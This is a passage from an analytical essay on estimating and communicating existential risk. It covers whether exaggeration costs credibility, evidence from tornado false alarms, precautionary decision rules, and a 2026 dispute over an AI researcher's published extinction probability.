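The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the most ambitious reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He accepts for the sake of argument that Thorstad's points make prevention 100 times less valuable. But he starts from an estimate that the future could hold $10^{52}$ people. Even if that estimate has only a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number of future people is so large that a 100-fold reduction doesn't undermine his case for prevention.

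Thorstad calls this way of arguing the *nontrivial probability gambit*. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from December 2025, he objects that his critics assign a probability to an extraordinary claim without giving new evidence for it. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would put its probability below $10^{-100}$. Most detailed stories about the distant future must be very unlikely, because they compete with one another.

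The strong version of the time of perils claims that the risk is startlingly high today, will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will stay that low for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad sees no reason to start by giving these claims a combined probability of 1%. He also warns that longtermists argue the same way about population growth, ethics and decision theory. Each time, they give up some orders of magnitude of expected value, and eventually they will have none left to give up.

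Chappell answered in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was an illustration. He finds a future of compulsory carols far less believable than one in which people become safe. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was whether the time of perils should get a very low credence, perhaps less than one in 10,000.

Chappell is right that showing lasting safety is improbable doesn't show that prevention has modest value, and Thorstad's papers give no argument that the probability of lasting safety is below the relevant threshold. But as Thorstad rightly points out, knowing the threshold doesn't tell us the probability. A longtermist who needs only a one in 200,000 chance of near-perfect safety still has to explain why the chance is at least that high. Wei Dai's argument about defences is part of an explanation, and it makes a fixed risk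 of 20% for millions of centuries look at least as strange as a lasting decline in risk. It is less useful to someone who starts from $10^{52}$ future people, because then nearly all the value comes from scenarios that nobody has much evidence about.

None of this affects the case for protecting people alive now, as Thorstad acknowledges in the 2022 and 2023 papers. But longtermists also need an estimate of the risk in later centuries, and they have put far less work into estimating that than into estimating today's risk. When Bernard looked in October 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum had six posts tagged with the time of perils.

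## How exaggeration can cost credibility

Few people who hear an estimate of existential risk can check it. They have to decide whether to trust whoever gave it to them, so advocates have a practical reason not to exaggerate, quite apart from honesty:

1. Audiences notice when somebody has overstated a risk.
2. They then trust that person less.
3. The distrust spreads to the person's sound warnings, and to other people who warn of similar dangers.
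4. The loss is larger than the attention the exaggeration gained.

The fourth premise depends on how often people get caught exaggerating. Suppose an exaggeration wins an advocate 10,000 supporters but would lose 30,000 if somebody exposed it. On average, it loses more supporters than it wins only if the chance of exposure is above one in three. Some of those 30,000 would be other advocates' supporters, so an advocate who counts only their own losses will exaggerate more than is good for the cause.

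### The car-crash comparison

The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern, gave less weight to people in the future partly because they may never exist. It assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. Stern's team needed a number for their model, but they had no measurement to base it on.

Ten years later, a report from the Global Priorities Project, a policy group at Oxford, repeated the figure. Peter Sandman, a consultant who has spent more than 40 years advising organisations on how to talk about risk, describes what happened next in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016).

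1. In the text of the report, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, wrote that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Sandman considers the word technically accurate but misleading.
2. A full-page pull-quote repeated the sentence and added that, "if this estimate is correct", extinction is over five times likelier than a car crash to kill the average person. The assumption had become an estimate.
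3. On 29 April 2016, *The Atlantic* published an article by Robinson Meyer called "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely", with the car-crash comparison as its subtitle. The "if" had gone.
4. A critic on the blogging site Tumblr pointed out that Stern had never offered the 0.1% as an empirical estimate.
5. The Global Priorities Project published a correction that accepted the point and linked to the critic. It also got *The Atlantic* to change its article. The magazine's note on the change gave Stern's assumption as a ".01 chance" a year, which is ten times too high.

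The arithmetic was fine. About one American in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year, or 0.011%, and 0.1% is roughly nine times as much. Over a century, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Other journalists made the number sound even firmer. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, told *Fortune* readers that the Stern Review believed there was a 0.1% chance. He also converted a lifetime crash risk of 1 in 120 into 1.2%, when it is 0.8%. In The Irish Times' *Apocalypse soon?*, the biochemist William Reville described the 9.5% as the report's own "sobering calculation". Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* repeated the comparison as something "we've previously estimated".

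Someone did notice the problem, but only by going back to the Stern Review. An expert who looked only at the calculation could miss it. *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article* (Mehta, 2016), by a statistician who had led an analytics team at the US Treasury, treats the 0.1% as the Oxford researchers' own figure. Mehta first objects that they compared extinction risk over a century with crash risk over a lifetime, when the average American has only 43 years left. But a shorter period lowers both risks. Over 43 years, a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% comes to 4.2% and the risk of dying in a crash to about 0.46%, so the ratio is still about nine. He also argues that a rare event is less likely early in a century and that the risk then "ramps higher", which isn't true of an event with the same chance every year.

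Mehta nevertheless concluded that the blunders "overwhelmingly negate their analysis" and dismissed the report's concern about 6°C of warming. "Telling a story with sloppy math hurts the evidence", he wrote. His response is an example of the third premise, because a bad comparison led him to reject the rest of the document.

Sandman drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the report's main point was that people take precautions against car crashes even though any one driver is unlikely to die in one, so they should also take precautions against unlikely catastrophes. That argument doesn't depend on extinction being more likely than a crash, so the correction didn't undermine it.

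The comparison might be true. Ord's estimate of one in six per century is about 0.18% a year, which is higher than Stern's assumption, though Ord's estimate includes catastrophes that leave people alive. Shulman and Thornley later used Ord's figures to argue that an American is about ten times as likely to die in a global disaster as in a car accident. Whatever the true risk is, the Global Priorities Project exaggerated by claiming more support for its number than it had.

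People often mistake a model's assumptions for predictions. Sandman recalls that in 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control fed some assumptions about a flu pandemic into a computer program, which gave a range of 2 million to 7.4 million deaths. The media widely reported this range as the agency's forecast.

The dispute was also short. Sandman had written his analysis for Faye Flam, a journalist working on a story for Bloomberg News. On 17 May, 18 days after the *Atlantic* article, her editors dropped the story because they thought readers had lost interest. Most people who saw the original headline probably never learned that it was wrong. Those people can't have lost trust in anyone over the error, but they may still believe the comparison.

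### What people do after false alarms

Tornado warnings are a better test of whether false alarms reduce credibility, because there are many of them and people can see whether a tornado came. In the United States, about three in four warnings are false alarms.

The strongest evidence that this does harm comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates, controlling for tornado strength and warning time. Expected deaths were 12–29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The deadly 2011 season seemed to support their finding. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of warnings had been false, and local forecaster James Spann said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that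 the high rate "killed people".

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people how they had responded to tornado warnings, which death counts don't show. They surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received warnings, within a month of each event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But the actual rate in a county did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. So if false alarms did change people's behaviour, it was not because they knew how often false alarms happened.

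They also disagreed about what a false alarm is. Some thought it meant that the siren had gone off by accident, and others called it a near miss when a tornado formed but changed direction.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found even less evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. It ran four surveys of 4,162 people across 12 south-eastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, about 87% of the tornado warnings in a participant's county over the previous five years had been false, and for roughly 30% of participants, all of them had been. Yet neither the false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

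Surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act on a warning. Perhaps people who take shelter are more likely to remember the false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that worries about a complacent public "may be overblown", although they relied on what people said they had done.

Trust can fall even if behaviour doesn't change much. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues studied how the errors people perceive affect their trust in the National Weather Service. According to the review by Lim and colleagues, both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust and their willingness to respond to future warnings. So experts can't protect their credibility just by giving low risk estimates. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress may also have lost credibility.

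Trainor and colleagues note that earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect. This evidence suggests that the first premise is weak, because people are bad at noticing how often a warning system is wrong. The second premise is stronger, but it applies to the errors people think they have seen.

These results may not carry over to existential risk. Going to the basement costs a few minutes, so it can be sensible to obey a warning that is wrong three times out of four. Let $p$ be the chance that a warning is right, $L$ the harm that acting on it would prevent, and $c$ the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

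$$pL > c.$$

If $c$ is tiny, a listener can lose a lot of trust before changing their mind. But $c$ is large when an advocate wants a company to stop training AI models or a country to give up fossil fuels, so a modest loss of trust could change the decision. Tornado studies could therefore miss an effect that matters for expensive precautions.

A tornado warning that proves false isn't an exaggeration. If forecasters issue a warning whenever the chance of a tornado is 25%, we should expect three-quarters of their warnings to be false. They accept this because missing a tornado is worse than a false alarm.

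### Whether honesty about uncertainty costs trust

Advocates who might be tempted to overstate their case for fear of sounding weak could admit doubt instead. Experiments suggest that they would lose little trust if they expressed the doubt as a numerical range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as the unemployment rate. Some saw only a number, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement in words that the number was uncertain. The range made people see the number as less certain, but it barely reduced their trust in the number or its source. A statement in words alone reduced trust more.

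The ranges in those experiments were narrow because statisticians can measure unemployment. An expert who says that the chance of extinction is between 0.1% and 50% is giving a much wider range, and people might not tolerate that much uncertainty.

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) describes experiments that tested different ways of presenting scientific projections about Covid-19 to more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term. But when the projections were later reversed, that gain could shrink, and trust in science could even fall.

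Pandemic projections can change within weeks, but most people who hear an extinction forecast for 2100 today will die before anyone can tell whether it was right. Someone who exaggerates the forecast might therefore benefit early on and never lose credibility for it. This is a serious weakness in the practical argument against exaggerating, though less so when the exaggeration rests on a source that people can look up, as the one in 2016 did.

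### Dire messages about the climate

A frightening message can put people off even when it is accurate. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either devastating consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is basically fair became more sceptical about global warming after reading the bleak version. Feinberg and Willer suggest that these students rejected the message because it threatened that belief. The sample was small, and the result depended on what people believed beforehand.

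*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, and found that presenting frightening facts about climate change got attention but did little else. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. Other interventions did more to increase belief in climate change and support for climate policies. None of the 11 got people to put more effort into a dull task that paid for real trees.

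The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also suggest that warnings about AI get people's attention and aren't simply dismissed on first hearing. A few existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. But the experiments tested a single exposure, so they don't address the credibility argument, which is about the effect of years of such headlines.

Sandman would not expect statistics to achieve much in either direction. He thinks people mostly judge a risk to be serious because they are upset about it, rather than the other way round, and that teaching them the figures does "shockingly little good". He gives several reasons why people fail to act on warnings about mass extinction:

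- The thought is unbearable, so they deny it.
- They think nothing can be done, or nothing that they could do.
- They don't feel it is their responsibility.
- It is so unlikely that they round the chance down to zero.
- They dislike the proposed precautions more than the danger.

Someone could ignore a warning for any of these reasons while fully trusting the speaker, so public indifference to a danger isn't evidence that the people warning about it have lost credibility. Exaggerating the risk also wouldn't address most of these reasons, because a higher estimate makes denial more tempting and doesn't give people any way to act.

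Sandman even advises the opposite of exaggeration for people who are torn between how terrible a catastrophe would be and how unlikely it is. He compares them to someone on a seesaw, who leans towards whichever side the speaker leaves empty. If you tell them how awful it would be, they answer that it probably won't happen. He suggests worrying them by saying, "Even though it's really awful, look how unlikely it is." If he is right, a modest estimate would persuade these listeners better than an inflated one. He bases this on a long career and doesn't report an experiment. He also limits the advice to ambivalent people, because those with no opinion will probably accept the speaker's.

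### Forecasts that have expired

Failed predictions should be easier to notice than bad sourcing, because anyone can check whether the predicted date has passed. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate-related apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without an apocalypse. They worry that a record like this undermines trust in climate science. The count shows that critics have many failed forecasts to cite, but it doesn't measure how many people have changed their minds because of them.

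The Irish Times column shows that a failed prediction can make someone more cautious about extinction forecasts in general, but not about one they already find convincing. Reville cites *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 book in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famines would kill hundreds of millions of people. Birth rates fell, new farming methods raised harvests, and the famines didn't come. Reville takes this as a reason to be careful with estimates of extinction risk. But a few paragraphs later, he warns that runaway warming might cause "the possible extinction of life on Earth" and calls for the world to declare an emergency.

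That example also shows that exaggerated forecasts can harm people when they are believed, apart from any later loss of credibility. Western governments believed the warnings about overpopulation and pressed poorer countries to control their populations, and India began a campaign of compulsory sterilisation.

### September 2026

The most prominent recent dispute about an estimate of existential risk began in the second week of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end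 of the decade. He said this was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives tone down their public language to sound sensible.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believe. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", he wrote. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to keep a superintelligence aligned with human aims. His post had 37.2 million views when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduced it the next day.

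*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to a television interview in which Coxon said that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus accepts that people at AI companies mean what they say, and he defends Coxon against false claims about his career and an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. But Marcus has never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human, and he thinks that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on war.

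Marcus's main complaint is that ten years of talk about doom have made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He thinks each new alarm persuades investors that the technology must be worth billions. This is almost the reverse of the argument that exaggerated warnings get ignored, because he thinks investors have listened and drawn the wrong conclusion. He offers no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, which AI's growing abilities and revenue could explain on their own.

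In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Gold (2026) argues that it is reasonable to warn the public about AI but "wildly irresponsible" to attach a probability. He thinks ordinary listeners who hear "10%" from somebody with an impressive job title assume that an expert has calculated it. In his view, there is no calculation and little expertise behind the number, since Hubinger left university in 2019 and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. He accepts that probabilities can help technical people compare their beliefs.

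In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She thinks it distracts from harms that have already happened, such as a fraud in which criminals used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

Hubinger probably didn't lose the trust of all these critics, because some were already skeptical of claims like his. Marcus had argued against similar claims in a book review a year earlier, and Shendruk writes that she has the same thought whenever talk of AI doom returns. Their reactions show how unsympathetic readers respond to a bare percentage, but we can't infer from a handful of writers how many of the people behind those 37.2 million views became more worried or more suspicious.

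As in 2016, the claim changed as people passed it on. Hubinger said "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. Shendruk quotes him correctly and then describes his claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys us "by 2030". She may have combined it with Coxon's "end of the decade", to which he had attached no number. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance by September 2036 would imply only about 4.4% by the end of 2030:

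$$1 - 0.9^{0.43} \approx 4.4\%.$$

The headline at Tom's Hardware kept the 10%, the ten years and Hubinger's job, but left out "I personally think".

### Whether a sincere high estimate is an exaggeration

Nobody quoted here has shown that Hubinger gave a higher figure than he believes, and Marcus, one of his sharpest critics, takes him at his word.

A sincere figure can still be an exaggeration if it goes beyond the evidence, but that is harder to judge. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave only a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave a higher probability for a worse event in a shorter time. That makes him an outlier, which is a reason for him to ask what he or the others have missed, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

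Hubinger has some evidence that outsiders lack. He knows how far Anthropic's alignment research has got, and he says it is not clearly on track. This evidence is relevant to whether people will be able to control a superintelligence, but it is much less relevant to whether an uncontrolled one would kill everybody, which is the step of the argument Marcus doubts. If Hubinger has put too much weight on the part he knows best, he has overestimated the risk without meaning to exaggerate it.

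Gold's underlying objection is that a percentage makes a judgement look like a measurement, which is as true of low numbers as of high ones. A sincere speaker can mislead people this way without overstating the risk, and saying "I personally think" is a fair attempt to avoid it.

Asking people like Hubinger to give a lower number for the sake of their credibility would encourage them to understate the risk. Coxon already accuses executives of softening what they say in public. If executives privately believe the risk is 10% but imply that it is negligible, they are misstating it as surely as someone who exaggerates, and they could also lose the public's trust when their real views come out.

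### What a safe decade would show

Hubinger gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction by September 2036. If humanity survives past that date, many people will probably say that he was wrong, but they will have very little reason to, because even a forecast of exactly 10% implies a 90% chance that humanity survives.

Suppose a listener hears one speaker put the risk over the next decade at 10% and another put it at 0.1%, and considers them equally credible. Survival was 90% likely on the first view and 99.9% likely on the second. After a safe decade, the probability that the listener should give to the first speaker's being right is

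$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.999} \approx 47\%.$$

The odds have moved from 50–50 to about 47–53. If both speakers repeated their forecasts every ten years, the second would become ten times as credible as the first only after about 22 safe decades in a row.

Survival counts much more heavily against someone who was nearly certain of disaster. If the first speaker had said 95%, a safe decade would cut their credibility from 50% to about 5%. Shendruk lists the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95% but gives no date by which he expects the catastrophe, so no particular safe decade can count against him.

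A long run of failures can also discredit moderate forecasts. If 48 people each gave a 10% chance to a different, unrelated disaster, the chance that none of the 48 would happen is

$$0.9^{48} \approx 0.6\%.$$

A listener who saw none of the 48 happen would have good reason to think this group's estimates ran high. The 48 expired climate forecasts don't fit this calculation neatly, because many of them concerned the same danger and some were stated as near certainties. Still, a public that has heard many warnings about many dangers isn't foolish to become harder to alarm, though surviving one decade is weaker evidence of exaggeration than the whole series would be.

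People may forget the probability and remember only that an expert said AI would kill everyone and that it didn't. Shendruk already compares P(doom) with religious predictions of the end of the world, which have been "wrong 100% of the time". Readers who took the deadline from her article will expect an answer by 2030, and could count the forecast as a failure more than five years before its actual deadline.

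A forecast of existential catastrophe looks alarmist if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and if it does, nobody will be left to give the forecaster credit. An advocate who honestly estimates the risk at 10% can therefore lose credibility even if the estimate was right. Lowering the estimate to 5% would hardly help, because a listener who forgets the percentage will remember either forecast as a prediction of doom.

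## When accuracy conflicts with other aims

People who estimate existential risks usually want to be accurate, but they also want to prevent disasters, persuade governments and avoid misleading the public. Each of these other aims can seem like a reason to give a higher or lower estimate than the evidence supports, or to give none at all.

### The cost of a missed catastrophe

The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol argued for hours that it was too cold to fly safely. Thiokol supplied the seals in the booster rockets. Its managers agreed with the engineers at first but gave way when NASA objected. The seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

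In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses the disaster to illustrate the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack can kill, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

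Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would fully prevent a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. A government then faces these costs:

| | A disaster was coming | No disaster was coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes the precaution** | $10 billion (disaster prevented) | $10 billion (false alarm) |
| **Does nothing** | $1 trillion (missed catastrophe) | Nothing |

The precaution is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above 1%. As with tornado warnings, acting is worthwhile when the probability $p$ times the loss prevented, $L$, exceeds the cost $c$, so $p$ must be above $c/L$.

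If the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, the bar falls to 0.1%. This is Price's rule in mathematical form.

A government that acts when the probability of disaster is just above 1% is almost 99% sure that no disaster is coming. This decision rule is already very cautious, so advisers should report their honest estimate. Suppose an adviser thinks the chance of disaster is 0.5% but tells two countries it is 6%, to be on the safe side. A disaster would cost each country $1 trillion. The first can protect itself for $1 billion, so it should act at any probability above 0.1%, and it would have acted on the honest estimate. The second would have to spend $50 billion, so it should act only above 5%. Because of the inflated estimate, it spends $50 billion to avoid an expected loss of $5 billion. No single exaggerated number can give both countries the right amount of caution, because protection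 costs them different amounts.

An accurate estimate of the space shuttle's risk was alarming enough that the *Challenger* engineers didn't need to exaggerate. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

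Price applies his rule to AI. He criticises *Nature*'s 2023 editorial for dismissing leading scientists' warnings as "fearmongering" without the expertise or the near-certainty that a dismissal would need. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

That limit leaves out the downsides of the precaution. With 8.2 billion people alive, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 820 expected deaths, which is enough to justify some research into the danger. It wouldn't justify stopping a technology if the delay would cause more than 820 deaths, for example by holding up new medicines, unless future generations count too. Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others. Both can be right, because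 researching a danger usually means giving up much less than banning something does.

Price also considers the objection that his rule would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. His rule therefore works only if the estimates are at least roughly accurate.

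### Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave probability a much smaller role. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he proposed a rule "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). Jonas thought that modern technology had made the stakes enormous, while our ability to predict its effects had fallen behind. The rule rests on the moral principle that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, or with what makes us human.

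The best argument for the rule is that some mistakes are permanent. People who wrongly turn down a technology can often adopt it later, but nobody can undo an extinction. If nobody knows enough to give a defensible probability, leaning towards the worse forecast at least guards against the permanent mistake.

Jonas also thought people had a duty to imagine such disasters and let themselves feel afraid, because they don't naturally fear for descendants they will never meet. He called this a "heuristics of fear". Imagining the loss of something shows people how much they value it, and he gave Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as an example. The imagined disasters serve "not as proofs but as illustrations". Even unlikely disasters can show people what they value, so Jonas's argument gives no reason to overstate their probability.

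Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, distinguishes Jonas's rule from the better-known precautionary principle. Under that principle, governments take provisional measures before the science is settled and adjust them as they learn more, but Jonas thought the uncertainty could never be resolved. According to Guillaume, the mere possibility of the worst case is enough for Jonas, and its probability isn't decisive.

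This makes the rule hard to apply when every option could end in disaster. Advanced AI might kill everyone, but it might also be what stops an engineered plague. Suppose a precaution removes a share $f$ of a risk $p$ but creates a new risk $q$ of an equally bad catastrophe. It is worth taking only if

$$(fp - q)\,L > c.$$

A precaution that halves a 1% risk but adds a new risk of 0.6% makes catastrophe more likely, so it can't be justified however large the potential loss $L$ is. A large potential loss is a reason for caution only when acting reduces the total risk, and checking whether it does requires comparing probabilities.

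Precautions could plausibly do harm. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) warn that people could use the threat of extinction to justify dangerous measures, and argue that the most influential approach in the field already recommends some. Jonas himself wondered whether an ecological crisis might call for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny". Dinneen reads this as another of his warnings, meant to get people to change voluntarily before force becomes the only option.

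### Being effective and being honest

Jonas also considered deceiving the public. He wrote that a "good lie" might have to do if the truth was too hard to bear. But he thought this might underestimate people, and that the "grim truth" could also inspire them. He called this the better hope.

A more respectable argument for exaggerating is that it corrects for listeners' skepticism. If listeners halve every estimate they hear from a campaigner, a campaigner who believes the risk is 10% could say 20% and leave them believing 10%. Jonas defended his own one-sidedness similarly, citing Aristotle's advice to lean away from the error you are more likely to make.

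Listeners who already halve campaigners' figures will start dividing by four once they learn that campaigners double them. An honest speaker who says 10% will then leave them believing 2.5%. Listeners also differ, and anyone who took a doubled figure of 20% at face value would have been misled from the start.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this conflict in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said scientists had to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. To do that they needed public support, which meant getting media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist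 had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

Critics often left out the last sentence. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society, and quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print, and the paper gave Schneider space to reply.

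Schneider wrote that he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave no time for either the caveats or the full range of threats. He recommended that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they also publish longer articles and books with the details for anyone interested. He also wanted them to tell audiences that "what to do" is a choice about values, while "what are the odds" is a scientific question, and to say which of their probabilities are subjective.

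His clarification is fair to the whole passage, although the sentence about scary scenarios sounds as if he accepts the practice as well as complaining about it. The bind is also less severe than he made it sound. It takes about four seconds to say "Probably not, but the chance is high enough to worry me." A short statement has to omit details, but it can still give the listener the right idea of how likely the danger is.

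### Understating a risk to seem respectable

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people who fear AI more often err by understating their fears. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The most serious danger they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought it could start in as little as three years.

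If the guests privately feared extinction, they gave the official a misleading picture of what they believed, even if everything they said about Iran was true. Such understatement can also spread. Suppose ten experts each think a risk is 10%, but each says 2% because that sounds more reasonable. Anyone who surveys them will conclude that experts think the risk is 2%, and any expert who defers to the others will lower their own estimate.

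Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Politicians treated AI regulation as a matter of competition with China or of protecting big companies, and he thinks a request for annual reports looks "fishy" when it comes from people who expect everyone to die. He admits that he and the drafter each read the same events as support for what they already thought.

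He considers the reception of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, better evidence. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they had distant personal connections with also responded well. But few of the celebrities they emailed replied, most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public.

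These results suggest that a blunt warning doesn't automatically make people stop listening. They are weak evidence that a blunt warning works better than a measured one, because nobody sent a milder book to a similar group, and praising a book is much easier than voting for a law. The endorsements surprised the drafter of SB 1047, who still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have done better in an earlier year.

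Soares asks people to say what they believe, not to sound as alarmed as he is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would be exaggerating if they adopted his book's title as their message. He also recommends treating the danger as obvious, and asking sceptics what they know that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies don't. That question is a reasonable reply to someone who calls the subject a fringe concern, but it can't show that extinction is likely, because experts who take the risk seriously disagree about its size.

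### The case against publishing a number

Someone with an honest estimate still has to decide whether to publish it as a number. Shendruk objects that a percentage makes it sound as if the speaker "knows something we don't". The number may also influence people who know it has no basis. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. This effect is called *anchoring*. If a random number can shift guesses that much, a number from a safety researcher at an AI company might well do the same.

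Some of the people most worried about AI also dislike the practice of quoting a probability of doom, or p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a forum post, reproduces Yudkowsky's objections. He says that the important question is how likely doom is given particular actions, that people with the same number can have very different pictures of the danger, and that most people lack the calibration training needed to give a meaningful answer. He also thinks the figure has become a badge of identity, like an astrological sign. The post also quotes Neel Nanda declining to give an interviewer a figure, though he had published one of 10–20% in 2022. Nanda said he wasn't very confident in his answer, and that the habit of asking for such quick guesses makes them seem more important than they are.

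Harford asks what such forecasts are for, and says many serve as small talk or bids for attention. Others build reputations, even without much accuracy. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising the predictions that came true. Harford accepts that forecasts can guide decisions where data are plentiful, as with traffic or the weather. He thinks an accurate forecast is unlikely in many other cases, and wouldn't be enough anyway.

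Harford gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast of total demand would have left the company unprepared, and Harford jokes that it should have hired a science-fiction writer. He doubts that a "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to begin a conversation about regulating AI or stopping it from killing everyone.

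The comparison with P(doom) is a good one, because a government can't tell from a total of 10% whether to worry about engineered viruses, weapons or a gradual loss of control. But people who use scenarios still need probabilities. After imagining a world of laptops, the computer company would still have had to decide how many mainframes to build, and that would depend on how likely that world was. Scenarios can also mislead people, because adding details often makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable.

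### The case for publishing one

Two people can agree that AI poses a "serious risk" while one means 0.1% and the other means 50%. They may not discover this until they argue about a law and can't understand each other's positions. For this reason, the forum post on Yudkowsky's objections recommends giving a numerical range instead of words such as "probably" or "very unlikely". Numbers are most useful for exposing large disagreements, because the difference between 0.1% and 50% explains far more about the policies people support than the difference between 40% and 50%.

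Vague forecasts also can't be proved wrong. Harford writes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed experts often make predictions such as "The economy of Ruritania may soon be facing a currency crisis", without defining a crisis or setting a deadline. Tetlock therefore required both, then waited to see whether the predictions came true.

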